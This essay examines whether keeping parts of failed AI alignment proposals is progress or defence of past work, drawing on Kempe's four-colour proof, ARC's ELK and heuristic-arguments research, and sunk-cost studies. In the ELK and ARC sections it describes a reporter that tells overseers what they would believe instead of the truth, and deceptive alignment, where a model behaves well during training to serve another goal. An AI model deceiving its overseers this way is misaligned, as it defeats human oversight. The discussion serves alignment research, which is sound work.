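# Salvaging Failed Alignment Proposals: Real Progress or Defence of Past Work

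## What does it mean to salvage a failed alignment proposal?

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what their developers or users intend. Much of it consists of alignment proposals, which are plans for doing this, each with a claim about why it would work. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and the claim is that the honest side has an advantage. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) judged debate and ten other proposals on four criteria. Two concern safety: whether training rewards the right goal (outer alignment), and whether the trained system pursues that goal (inner alignment). The other two concern competitiveness: whether developers can afford to train a system this way, and whether the finished system can do what its rivals do. A proposal that fails on one criterion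 may still be sound on the others.

When an alignment proposal fails, researchers seldom abandon all of it. They keep a training technique, a definition or a way of posing the problem, and continue working with it. This can be ordinary scientific progress, but it can also be a way to defend work they have already done or to claim undeserved credit for it. Telling these apart requires looking carefully at how the proposal failed and what people now claim for the part they kept.

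### How proposals fail

Sometimes a critic finds a flaw in a proposal's reasoning by describing a case where the training would not produce the promised behaviour. This weakens the claim about why the plan would work, but the techniques may still be useful for other reasons.

A proposal can also fail when researchers test its method against a baseline, the simplest existing method for the same task, and the baseline does as well or better. This result casts doubt on the technique, at least for that task, but the problem it was meant to solve remains and may be better understood than before.

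Many proposals are never tested because nobody builds them. They may cost too much, or AI may develop in unforeseen ways. Calling this "failure" is slightly loose, because the plan did not do its job but nobody has learnt whether it could have. Neither the lack of a refutation nor the lack of use is evidence about whether it would have worked.

Salvaging a failed alignment proposal means keeping one or more of its components after the proposal has failed. A component is a part that people can use or test without the rest, such as a technique, a definition, a theorem, or a way of stating the problem. The term "salvage" implies neither praise nor blame. It differs from vindication, which is evidence that the proposal's central claim was right.

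### Three claims that people run together

Suppose a research group publishes a plan for catching deceptive AI systems. The plan fails, but people use software from the project every day, and someone says the project succeeded after all. They could mean that the software works, that the research was worth doing, or that the plan was right. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

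The software may work even though the research was a poor use of money, perhaps because a much cheaper tool does the same job, or because a competent engineer would have written the same program in a month without any theory of deception. The research may also have been worth doing even though the plan was wrong, if it refuted the plan clearly enough to stop other groups from spending years on the same idea. This can be true even if no component survives. And a plan can be right as a whole even if none of its parts is useful alone.

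Only the claim that the plan was right concerns vindication. The claim that the work was worth doing is about the past, and it can mean either that the project was a sensible bet given what people knew at the time or that it produced something useful. A project can be a sensible bet and still produce nothing. Neither meaning settles whether to continue, because the effort already spent can't be recovered.

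### Kempe's proof

We can check all three claims against a case from mathematics. In 1852 Francis Guthrie noticed that four colours seemed to be enough to colour any map so that countries sharing a border differ. (Countries that meet only at a point may match.) In 1879 Alfred Kempe published an argument that other mathematicians accepted as a proof until 1890, when Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's procedure fails.

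Kempe argued by contradiction. He assumed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. He showed, correctly, that every map contains a country with five or fewer neighbours. If such a country, X, is removed from this smallest map, four colours are enough for what remains, because it is smaller still. If X can then always be put back and given one of the four colours, the original map did not need five, which contradicts the assumption. X has a spare colour if it has three or fewer neighbours, but four or five neighbours may already use all four colours, and then some of the map has to be recoloured to free one.

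Kempe invented what mathematicians now call a Kempe chain to do the recolouring. A chain starts from one country and uses two colours, that country's own and one other. It consists of every country that can be reached from the start by crossing only countries of those two colours. *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?* (Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues, 2009) points out that swapping the two colours throughout a chain keeps the colouring legal. Neighbours inside the chain still differ, and any country bordering the chain has one of the other two colours, since otherwise it would be part of the chain.

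In a small map, an uncoloured country X has four neighbours, which in order around it are A (red), B (blue), C (green) and D (yellow). Another country, P, is green and borders A, B and D. The red–green chain from A consists of A and P. Swapping their colours makes A green and P red. X then has no red neighbour, so it can be coloured red.

If we add a red country Q that borders P, B and C, the red–green chain from A runs through P and Q to C. Exchanging colours along this chain doesn't help, because A and C only trade colours. But the chain and X form a closed loop around B, so a blue–yellow chain that starts at B cannot reach D. We can therefore exchange colours along B's chain, which turns B yellow while D stays yellow, and then colour X blue. One of these two moves always works, so Kempe's treatment of four neighbours is correct.

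With five neighbours and four colours, one colour has to appear twice. Sipka's *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* sets out the hard case, in which A is red, B blue, C yellow, D green and E blue, a red–yellow chain joins A to C, and a red–green chain joins A to D. To free blue, Kempe had to change both B and E, so he exchanged blue and green starting from B, and blue and yellow starting from E. The red–yellow chain keeps the exchange at B away from D, and the red–green chain keeps the exchange at E away from C. Either exchange is safe by itself, but Kempe was wrong to rely on both chains while making both exchanges.

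Nine countries are enough to show the fault. The table lists the eight countries other than X, their starting colours, and the effect of making the two exchanges in turn.

| Country | Borders | Start | After the exchange from B | After the exchange from E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | X, B, E, F, G | red | red | red |
| B | X, A, C, F | blue | green | green |
| C | X, B, D, F, H | yellow | yellow | blue |
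| D | X, C, E, G, H | green | green | green |
| E | X, A, D, G | blue | blue | yellow |
| F | A, B, C, G, H | green | blue | yellow |
| G | A, D, E, F, H | yellow | yellow | blue |
| H | C, D, F, G | red | red | red |

At the start, one wall runs A–G–H–C and the other runs A–F–H–D, and they cross at H. The exchange from B turns F blue, and F was part of the wall between E and C. The blue–yellow chain from E now runs through G and F to C, so the second exchange turns C blue, and X still has neighbours of all four colours. Starting with the exchange from E fails in the same way, at D. Making both exchanges at once, as Kempe did, turns F and G blue, although they share a border.

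This map can still be coloured with four colours, with B, E and H blue, X and G red, A and C yellow, and D and F green. *Snarks from a Kaszonyi perspective* (2013) notes that Heawood's own example likewise exposed a fatal flaw in Kempe's argument but was not a counterexample to the theorem.

Gethner and colleagues turned Kempe's procedure into a computer program and had five groups implement it separately. It never fails on a map of eight countries or fewer. For two awkward nine-country maps, the groups ran every possible order in which the program could take the countries. Four of the five versions failed on roughly 14 per cent of the orders for one map and under 2 per cent for the other, and the fifth version failed less often. Kempe's method is therefore a decent practical way to colour small maps, but it does not work as a proof in the five-neighbour case, because a proof has to cover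 every map. The same results can support a modest claim for a method even though they refute the claim its author made.

### What survived

Heawood described his aim as "rather destructive than constructive", according to MacTutor's *The four colour theorem*, but the paper that refuted Kempe also contained a new theorem. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, writes that Heawood could "salvage enough" of the argument to prove that five colours are enough for every map. The difficult case is when the five neighbours of X all have different colours, but a single exchange then frees a colour for X. If A and C lie in different chains of their two colours, swapping the colours in A's chain frees A's colour. Otherwise, the chain joining A and C separates B from D, and swapping the colours in B's chain of B and D colours frees B's colour. Rutherford (2026), in *The Four Colour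 Theorem at Fifty*, adds that the two chains in this argument have no colour in common, so they cannot interfere as Kempe's did.

Kempe had also shown that every map contains a country with two, three, four or five neighbours. Mathematicians now call an arrangement of countries a configuration, and a list like this one an unavoidable set. He had shown too that a country with two, three or four neighbours cannot occur in a smallest map that needs five colours, which makes those three configurations "reducible". To prove the theorem, it is enough to find an unavoidable set whose members are all reducible, and Kempe had done this except for the country with five neighbours.

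George Birkhoff took up reducibility in 1913. One of his configurations consists of four countries with five neighbours each, inside a ring of six others. The ring can be coloured in 31 essentially different ways. Sixteen of these colourings extend directly to the four countries inside, and the other fifteen do so after suitable Kempe exchanges. Heinrich Heesch later found a systematic way to construct unavoidable sets, and he and Karl Dürre programmed a computer to run the reducibility tests. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the proof in 1976. They used some 1,500 configurations in place of the one Kempe had failed to handle and, by MacTutor's count, 1,200 hours of computer time. They called their methods "basically extensions of valid parts of Kempe's proof".

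The components, Kempe exchanges and the four-neighbour case, are clearly sound, and later proofs rely on both.

The research was very probably worth doing. It took one man's spare time and produced tools that mathematicians used for a century. On the other hand, the profession believed a false proof for eleven years, and somebody else might have found the chains soon enough. It is less clear that those who came after him spent their time well. Birkhoff's paper laid the ground for all later work on reducible configurations, but Wilson reports that Birkhoff regretted the time he had spent on the problem. He could have been right, since he might have done something better with those years even though his components proved useful.

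Whether Kempe was right depends on what we take him to have proposed. Four colours are enough, as he said, and his general strategy eventually succeeded. But others had already conjectured the result, and in 1879 he offered a proof of it. The proof's central claim was that its argument establishes the theorem, which was false and still is. Appel and Haken proved the theorem by using a different argument at the step where Kempe went wrong. By the definition above, Kempe's proof has not been vindicated and never will be. He seems to have understood this, since he reported the error to the London Mathematical Society himself and said he could not correct it.

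According to BookofProofs' *Kempe, Alfred Bray*, writers in 1923 passed over Kempe's failed proof as an embarrassment, as if a wrong proof could contain nothing of value. In a field where researchers usually assess their own past work, the mistake to watch for is the opposite one, concluding that a whole proposal is sound because parts of it are valuable.

### Why alignment is harder to judge

Guthrie's question had an exact statement, so Heawood needed only one map, and any patient reader could check it with four coloured pencils. Partial progress could be measured too. By 1922 mathematicians knew that four colours were enough for every map of up to 25 countries, and by the middle of the century the figure was 35. Alignment has no such measure, and researchers do not fully agree on what the question is. *AI Risk Intro 2*, an introduction to the field, reports the view that people are still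 confused about what words like "intelligence", "values" and "optimisers" mean, and that any present work is therefore "definitely not reliable". That view is probably too pessimistic about components, which researchers can often test against a baseline today, but it is more accurate about whole proposals. Most proposals concern systems more capable than today's, in situations that nobody has tried, and researchers seldom have a proof or a decisive experiment to settle whether the plan would have worked.

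Even though Kempe's question was exact, nobody knew between 1890 and 1976 whether his conclusion was true. Mathematicians knew that his argument was flawed and that his chains were useful. Someone who salvages part of an alignment proposal is usually in the same position, with a working tool but no answer to the original question.

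## Why do some researchers expect progress to come from failed proposals?

Some alignment researchers expect every current proposal to fail but still want people to work on them. Adam Shimi, who then worked at the AI safety company Conjecture, defended this view in its post *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022). He would not bet on any existing proposal, but he thinks the field is making progress. In his account, researchers usually solve hard problems by starting from ideas that look inadequate and correcting them, often keeping only a small part, rather than through one clearly correct insight.

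Much of his case is historical. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. Einstein built on many unconvincing attempts to unify mechanics and electromagnetism. The phrase "productive mistakes" goes back to the mathematician Goro Shimura, who wrote that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for "making many mistakes, mostly in the right direction". Shimura tried to copy him and found it hard to make good mistakes.

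Shimi then goes through the alignment agendas of his day, saying what he doubts and what he values in each. For instance, some theorems show that many different goals would give an AI system reason to seek power. He suspects that they leave out how such a system would spend its power, but he thinks stating the idea formally made its subtleties easier to see. He also disagrees with the constraints, the framing and every proposed solution for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. He values the problem because it pushes people either to solve it or to say exactly why it is impossible or irrelevant.

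Shimi wants failed proposals to provide evidence about the problem. He thinks that any one line of attack yields less evidence the longer people pursue it, so he prefers a varied field to ten copies of its best researcher. He does not defend every proposal, and says that the people he discusses all understand the basic difficulties. He also admits that science usually moves too slowly for the 5 to 15 years he thinks are left, so he wants to look for ways to speed it up.

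Following one alignment agenda from its early failures to the present is more useful than drawing on the history of science, which has examples for almost any view of research. ELK is a good choice because failure was part of its research method from the start.

### Builder and breaker

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, published its report on ELK late that year. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the goal as getting a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answer. The ELK report's example is a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery, and a network called the predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after each possible plan. The owner approves plans that end with a diamond on the screen. But a plan might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front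 of the camera. If the predictor has modelled the theft to forecast the video, information about the theft is somewhere in its internal activity, where the owner can't see it.

ARC's researchers look for a solution by playing a game with two roles, which the report's outline on Longterm Wiki defines. The "builder" proposes a training strategy, and the "breaker" tries to construct a case where it works poorly. The breaker doesn't have to show that the case is likely. Neither role requires running experiments, so the researchers can reject a bad idea in an afternoon.

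The builder's simplest proposal is to train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal activity and answer questions about the vault. People label the cases where they are sure what happened, and training rewards the reporter for matching their labels.

The breaker replies that two different reporters would do equally well in training. An honest reporter finds the predictor's own information about the diamond and translates it into an answer. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

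| What happens | What a person believes | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in view | It is there | It is there | It is there |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | It is gone | It is gone | It is gone |
| A thief takes it and leaves a picture | It is there | It is gone | It is there |

The two reporters give different answers only when people are wrong, and people can't knowingly label those cases. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares the AI's choice between them to a coin toss. The honest reporter's odds can be worse than that, because if the training data includes a well-hidden theft, a person will label it "there" and training will penalise the honest reporter for being right.

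The builder next keeps the labelled cases and adds a way to break the tie, such as penalising complicated reporters. The builder hopes that a reporter that looks up one fact in the predictor can be simpler than one that imitates a whole person. The breaker then describes a predictor that represents the world in terms so foreign that none resembles "diamond". Translating from those terms could require a more complicated reporter than imitating a person does. As predictors grow, the translation may get harder while the human simulator can stay the same size, in which case the penalty would favour the wrong reporter.

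Both proposals fail, but the human simulator remains useful as a standard test for the builder's later proposals. Any ELK proposal has to make training favour the honest reporter over the human simulator. ARC said in its prize announcement that it could describe how each strategy it had thought of could fail, though these failures might or might not occur in practice. It described its main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems hard.

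A long run of failures might also show that a problem has no solution. One commenter under Shimi's post pointed to the general fifth-degree equation. Mathematicians proved that no formula in radicals solves it, which freed others to work on something else. The commenter later reported that Shimi was open to impossibility arguments for alignment too. ARC's breaker has produced nothing that strong, because a counterexample to each known strategy does not rule out unknown ones.

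### From honest answers to explanations

In 2022 ARC turned to a different way of catching the thief. Suppose we had an explanation of why the cameras keep showing a diamond during training. It would include the diamond sitting on its stand and light travelling from it to the lens. When a new plan also leads to a diamond on the screen, a program could check whether the same explanation applies and raise an alarm if the picture has another cause. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It doesn't need a reporter or a human judgement on each answer, so the human simulator has nothing to imitate.

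ARC hoped the same method would expose deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well during training because doing so serves some other goal. The explanations would be mathematical objects, probably far too large for anyone to read, and another program would use them.

They would also have to be looser than proofs. Mathematicians already accept what ARC calls heuristic arguments. A standard example is the argument for the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about once in 191 tries, and the expected number of pairs would grow without limit as we kept counting. The two aren't quite independent, since n + 2 is odd whenever n is, and allowing for links like this raises the rate to about one in 145. Nobody has proved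 the conjecture, but few mathematicians doubt it. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), ARC tried to turn this style of reasoning into a formal method, in which quantities are treated as unrelated until an argument shows a connection.

The agenda assumes what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact. A trained network is a mathematical object, so a surprising pattern in its behaviour should have an explanation too. ARC planned to search for it while the network trained.

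### Matolcsi's criticism

David Matolcsi worked on this plan from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in it, for reasons he sets out in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025). He gives the ambitious version roughly no chance of success, while his colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20 per cent. He acknowledges that his figure isn't a careful estimate. With stakes this high, he would have felt obliged to stay if he had given any larger number.

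Matolcsi worries most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text does, and the reason the text does lies in American history. An explanation of the model therefore has to include this pattern as a brute fact. But if it can also treat "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, it is useless for alignment, because a deceptive model could show the same pattern. Matolcsi sees no principled way to decide which facts can be left unexplained.

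At the time, ARC hoped to avoid drawing one by giving the search a fixed budget and a measure of which explanations matter most. Matolcsi doubted that anyone could construct the measure. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that the two are connected. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity and never find the deception.

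Matolcsi also questioned the no-coincidence principle. The Hadamard conjecture says that a certain kind of square table of plus and minus ones exists at every size divisible by four. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to suppose that the conjecture is false or that everybody has missed the explanation, which Matolcsi calls an awkward foundation for an alignment agenda. A reader of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, an overview of the plan, objected more mildly that heuristic arguments are useful but no result yet justifies basing the whole plan on them.

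Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that the research will produce a neat practical technique. If it does, he wants people to judge the technique by the ordinary standards of work on the insides of neural networks, and not to think less of ARC because its larger plan failed. But he considers working on a hopeless plan for its by-products a somewhat useful but suboptimal way to spend time, and he believes ARC would agree. This seriously limits the case for salvage, because by-products can be welcome after a plan fails and still be a poor reason to start one.

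One of Matolcsi's former colleagues offered another defence of the work, which was that a theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if the plan for using it changed. Matolcsi answered that even this intermediate goal requires an account of brute facts. After discussing it with others, the colleague conceded that any realistic use in alignment would have to deal with brute facts. ARC, to its credit, recommends Matolcsi's posts on its website.

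### Competing with random sampling

ARC had already compared its techniques with simpler ones for estimating how often a small language model produces some very rare output. According to a summary of Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, ARC's methods, which examine the model's internals, did better than plain random sampling but worse than sophisticated sampling methods that ignored the internals. ARC then moved to simpler networks.

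In 2025 ARC also adopted random sampling as the benchmark for deciding when its methods are good enough. Eric Neyman writes in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) that the organisation previously had no particular benchmark. To estimate a network's average output to a tolerance ε by sampling, we can run it on 1/ε² random inputs and take the mean, so a tolerance of 0.01 takes 10,000 runs. The expected squared error is then ε² times the variance of the output.

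ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, no larger than a fixed multiple of the network's size, that lets an algorithm match the accuracy of sampling in about the same time by reasoning from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of reasoning from structure, but it gives an example of how this differs from sampling. Suppose an algorithm checks a hundred inputs and gets the output 1 every time. A sampler concludes that the average output is 1. ARC's algorithm is allowed to count only those hundred inputs, unless its explanation gives a reason to expect the same output elsewhere.

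Knowing a model's structure should be most valuable for estimating the risk of rare disasters. Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of the catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, and finding a case by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows the three conditions can estimate each probability separately and multiply them, using about three million runs in total.

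Neyman still thinks like a breaker here. He begins with a version of the principle and then points out that an explanation could satisfy it by writing down the right average for the algorithm to copy. To close this loophole, he gives the network an additional random input and requires the estimates to be accurate on average over its possible values, since a short explanation can't list the answer for all of them.

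In 2026 ARC met its benchmark for one kind of network. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* deals with simple layered networks whose weights are random because they haven't been trained. Its algorithm starts with the statistics of the inputs and works out approximately how each layer changes them, including averages, variances and more complicated correlations, without ever running the network on an input. For a network of width n and fixed depth, it needs about n times less computation than sampling for comparable accuracy, provided the network is wide enough. In tests with four hidden layers of width 256, it outperformed sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases it used less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. However, it often took longer to run, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise it for the hardware.

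The basic technique, cumulant propagation, comes from ARC's 2022 paper on heuristic arguments, so it is a real example of a component that outlasted the plan it was part of. But ARC says it found the details that made the technique accurate only because it had reoriented its research around beating sampling.

### Is the original problem nearer to a solution?

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026), who has returned as executive director, describes a plan that now rests on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that people can find such explanations for neural networks without prohibitive effort, to which he gives a less than even chance. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk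 of an AI takeover, so even at these odds the next few years' work might cut that risk from, say, 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

In the comments he says that ARC can't yet succeed even for the simplest networks, and that explaining its AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. AlgZoo models are tiny networks trained on tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. The 2026 method depends on weights being random, and training creates complicated correlations that the method would ignore. ARC has ideas for tracking these correlations but no working algorithm.

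ARC has kept the problem of the misleading camera, the goal of a method that will still work on far more capable systems, cumulant propagation, and the habit of attacking its own formulations. It has dropped the search for a training penalty that singles out the honest reporter, and has given lower priority to a complete formal language for heuristic arguments. It has also given little attention to the link back to ELK. Christiano writes that ARC hasn't spent much time recently on using explanations to get at the causes of what we observe, because he expects finding the explanations to be the bottleneck.

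In 2026, a researcher who had just returned to ARC also gave a new answer to Matolcsi's objections. In a purely computational system, the researcher now says, ARC will explain everything, and it will allow brute facts only about data that comes in from the world. ARC once considered treating the value of a queen to a chess program as a brute fact, but would now derive it. Even facts about the data should preferably be simple, like "Obama follows Barack", whereas "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself. The problem of setting priorities mostly goes away too, because the explanation covers all the structure the network has learnt instead of only what is relevant to chosen questions. The estimating algorithm uses its running time on whatever is left over.

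This reply removes some of the vagueness Matolcsi complained about, but the researcher admits that the changes make the agenda look far more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. The philosopher Imre Lakatos would have asked whether such a revision predicts anything new. This one does, since it implies that ARC should be able to explain AlgZoo completely, though nobody has yet done so by ARC's standard. Matolcsi thanked the researcher for the update and said he was no longer close enough to the work to engage with it.

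ELK remains unsolved. If both of Christiano's bets are right, ARC has completed an early step of a long solution. If explanations of trained networks turn out to be too hard to find, ARC has a better way to estimate the average output of networks that nobody would use, and ELK is about where it was in 2021. The evidence so far doesn't settle which is true, though the absence of any result for a fully trained network should lower hopes somewhat.

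### Useful for this problem

A commenter under Shimi's post pointed out that historians can find many poor-looking ideas that ended up solving some important problem. But alignment researchers need an idea that starts as an attempt to solve alignment and ends up solving it, rather than some other problem.

Kempe's chains would pass this test, because they eventually helped to prove the theorem he had been working on. ARC's progress on random networks hasn't passed it yet, and the colleague who told Matolcsi that a theory of heuristic arguments would be "useful for something" made the weaker claim almost word for word. Still, the commenter did not want researchers to consider only complete solutions, and agreed that partly failed ideas can contain something worth keeping. But the commenter could not say what researchers should aim for to produce such ideas, and nobody in the discussion had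 a convincing answer. A modest requirement would be that anyone who keeps a component should be able to name the steps that remain between it and solving the original problem. ARC can name them, although one is enormous.

### Lucky mistakes

The same commenter suspected that many ideas that looked like garbage at first really were garbage. Shimi's examples are all ideas that succeeded, so they don't show how often a hopeless-looking idea succeeds. Suppose a thousand ideas look hopeless and ten of them turn out to matter, while two other important ideas looked good from the start. Ten of the twelve important ideas, or 83 per cent, began by looking hopeless, but a hopeless-looking idea picked at random has only a 1 per cent chance of mattering.

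Shimi grants that most attempts will be garbage, but he recommends a habit from the investor Paul Graham, who looks at an unimpressive start-up and asks what giant company it might become. Graham notes that he can often find an answer. The habit helps generate ideas but is a poor way to choose among them, because an imaginative person can tell such a story about nearly anything.

A better reply is to look at all of a programme's attempts, including the ones that didn't last. ARC's record includes cumulant propagation, which eventually outperformed sampling on random networks, but also the methods for small language models that did worse than cleverer sampling, and every ELK strategy that the breaker defeated. This record supports Shimi's claim that failed work can leave useful parts. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, because ARC is one small group (the Shallow Review's *Heuristic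 explanations* estimates one to ten full-time researchers), and we are looking at it partly because it has had some success.

### Missing the hard part

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained in 2022 that most alignment plans do not address the difficulty he expects to be fatal. He predicts a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI system's abilities begin to generalise far beyond its training while its alignment does not. He thinks a plan that works only before this point does not address that difficulty.

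Soares applied this to ELK in an imagined dialogue, in which a decoder trained alongside the main system reads its knowledge and exposes bad intentions so that further training can remove them. He says that after a sharp left turn, the system's new abilities may not come from training, much as most human technology comes from culture rather than genes. Training might then be unable to correct the system quickly, and the decoder might be unable to read the system's new concepts. If the decoder can keep up, it has probably gone through a sharp left turn of its own, so its makers need another way to keep it honest.

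Soares warns that his dialogues may misrepresent the people in them, and he praises everyone who tries. He does not require a plan to be likely to work. He doubts John Wentworth's "natural abstractions" agenda, which supposes that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so that people could learn to recognise an AI system's concepts. But he welcomes the agenda because its success would solve a large part of the hard problem. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent agendas of that sort, he would begin to think the odds were favourable. Soares and Shimi therefore both want many long shots, but they disagree about whether the existing ones are aimed at the right thing. The danger Soares sees, which he calls "death by problem not assailed", is that researchers will fail to work on the hard problem.

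One reply is that the sharp left turn may never come, or may come in a milder form that researchers can handle with ordinary methods. Christiano puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at only 20 to 30 per cent. Another reply is that the objection can be raised within ARC's game, where the breaker can describe a sharp left turn as a counterexample and the builder must then deal with it.

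ARC has not fully answered Soares's objection, however. The researcher who replied to Matolcsi in 2026 said that the agenda is a way to align systems "in the current paradigm" and offers no guarantee about further AI systems that an aligned one might build. The work may still have value even on Soares's view, since he says that solving the hard part is necessary but not sufficient and that there are other real problems to attack.

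### Working where the light is

Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, has a theory about why so much work misses its target. He compares the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In his main example, Alice spends a few months on ELK, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for governance work. Bob spends the same months on debate, produces some toy results, feels that he is making progress, and keeps his funding. If this happens across a field, most of those who remain will be working on whatever is easy, even if each of them is honest.

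He adds a psychological explanation. Carol starts on ELK and notices that tampering with the sensors destroys the feedback she would need to detect it. She wonders for a few seconds whether she could do without reliable sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and returns to an easier version of the problem. Afterwards she tells herself that her simplifying assumption was necessary or that marginal progress is still useful.

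The story of Alice and Bob is especially awkward for anyone who hopes to gain from failed proposals. Alice has learnt more about the hard problem than Bob, but she has no results and is gone. The components that a field keeps may simply be the ones that produced results soonest, so a salvaged tool can be popular for the same reason that Bob is funded.

Wentworth doesn't measure how much research fits his description. He assumes that most of it does, apologises for being unfair, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. He also grants that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Another weakness is that, in his account of Carol, he treats people's reasons for simplifying a problem as excuses, when those reasons are sometimes correct. For example, mathematicians who proved the four-colour theorem for maps of up to 25 countries were working on an easier version of the problem.

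ARC's path from ELK to untrained networks could be the same as Carol's. Matolcsi feared this when he warned that working on small algorithmic tasks would sidestep the questions that worried him most. ARC replies that it is starting with random networks because they are like the base case in a proof by induction, with training as the step still to come. Outsiders can't tell which description is right until someone takes that step or gives up on it. Christiano has said what would make him give up, which Carol never does. ARC is prepared to abandon any method that doesn't scale as well as training, and if the whole approach is failing, Christiano sees a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months, or by about the middle of 2027.

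## When is past effort a bad reason to continue?

A group whose proposal has failed must decide whether to keep working on what is left of it. The group should weigh the future costs and benefits of each option and ignore past ones, a rule that Heath (1995) counts among the most basic principles of economics. Money, time or reputation that no present choice can recover is a sunk cost. It stays the same whichever option the group chooses, so it can't favour one over another.

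Suppose a team has spent three years on an alignment proposal that failed, but one component still looks promising. Continuing with it would take resources worth 2 and give a 30 per cent chance of a result worth 10, with both measured in the same arbitrary unit. The expected net benefit is 3 − 2 = 1. Switching to another approach would take resources worth 4 and give a 60 per cent chance of the same result, for an expected net benefit of 6 − 4 = 2, so the team should switch.

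Now suppose the new approach needs mathematics that nobody on the team knows, and learning it raises the switching cost to 6. Switching then has a net value of zero, and the team should continue. The two options would be equally good if switching cost 5. These calculations don't include the three years already spent, so a team that had spent three weeks but faced the same costs and chances should make the same choices.

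### Paying more for the same plays

It is hard to test whether people follow the rule, because those who pay more for something usually wanted it more to begin with. A keen theatregoer might buy expensive tickets and also go often, without any bias. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, avoided this problem by assigning prices at random. The first 60 people who asked for a season ticket at the Ohio University Theater either paid the normal $15 or got a promotional discount of $2 or $7. The researchers excluded six people who had bought as couples and collected the other 54 people's ticket stubs at each of the season's ten plays.

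| Price paid | People | Average tickets used, first five plays | Average tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | 18 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 19 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 17 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

Once they had their tickets, everyone could see the same plays at no further charge, so the price they had paid should have made no difference. But those who had paid full price used about 0.8 more tickets in the first half of the season. This is thin evidence for such a well-known experiment. The differences were significant only on a one-sided test, which Arkes and Blumer used because they had predicted the direction, and there was no significant difference in the second half. Oddly, a $7 discount also had no more effect than a $2 one.

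Arkes and Blumer found much larger effects when they asked students about imaginary decisions. In one story, a company is 90 per cent of the way through a $10 million project to build a plane that radar can't detect when a rival starts selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10 per cent of the money to finish it. When the company had spent nothing and could put its last $1 million of research funds into such a plane, only 10 of 60 would have gone ahead. Other students estimated the plane's chance of financial success at an average of 41 per cent if the company had already invested and 34 per cent if it hadn't.

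An inflated estimate lets people break the rule while seeming to follow it. In the first version of the worked example, the team should switch unless continuing has more than a 40 per cent chance of success. A researcher who inflates the estimate from 30 to 45 per cent will therefore continue. An error of seven percentage points, like the one in the plane story, wouldn't change this decision but could easily change a closer one. Optimism doesn't fully explain why people continue, though. Arkes and Hutzel, in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*, found that people still favoured continuing when the story gave them the exact chance of success.

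Arkes and Blumer think that people mainly want to avoid looking wasteful. In another of their stories, the owner of a printing company can buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. When the owner had just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students said they would buy the press. When the money had just gone on a different press, only 43 of 81 did. The result isn't clean, because a company with a new press may have less need of another. But it illustrates one danger in salvage, that a team with a newly finished tool has a motive to overlook a better one.

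Knowing about the sunk cost fallacy may not help much. Arkes and Blumer asked three groups of about 60 students to imagine that they had paid for two ski trips but could go on only one. About a third of each group chose the more expensive trip over the one they expected to enjoy more, including the group taking an economics course that had covered sunk costs that term.

### Standing by one's own decision

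In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) tested whether people keep funding a failing project because they chose it. He had 240 business students play a company's financial officer. In the scenario, the company gave $10 million to one of two development programmes, and five years later the student divided another $20 million between them. Staw varied whether the student or someone else had made the first decision, and whether the chosen programme had done well or badly. Students gave that programme the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly.

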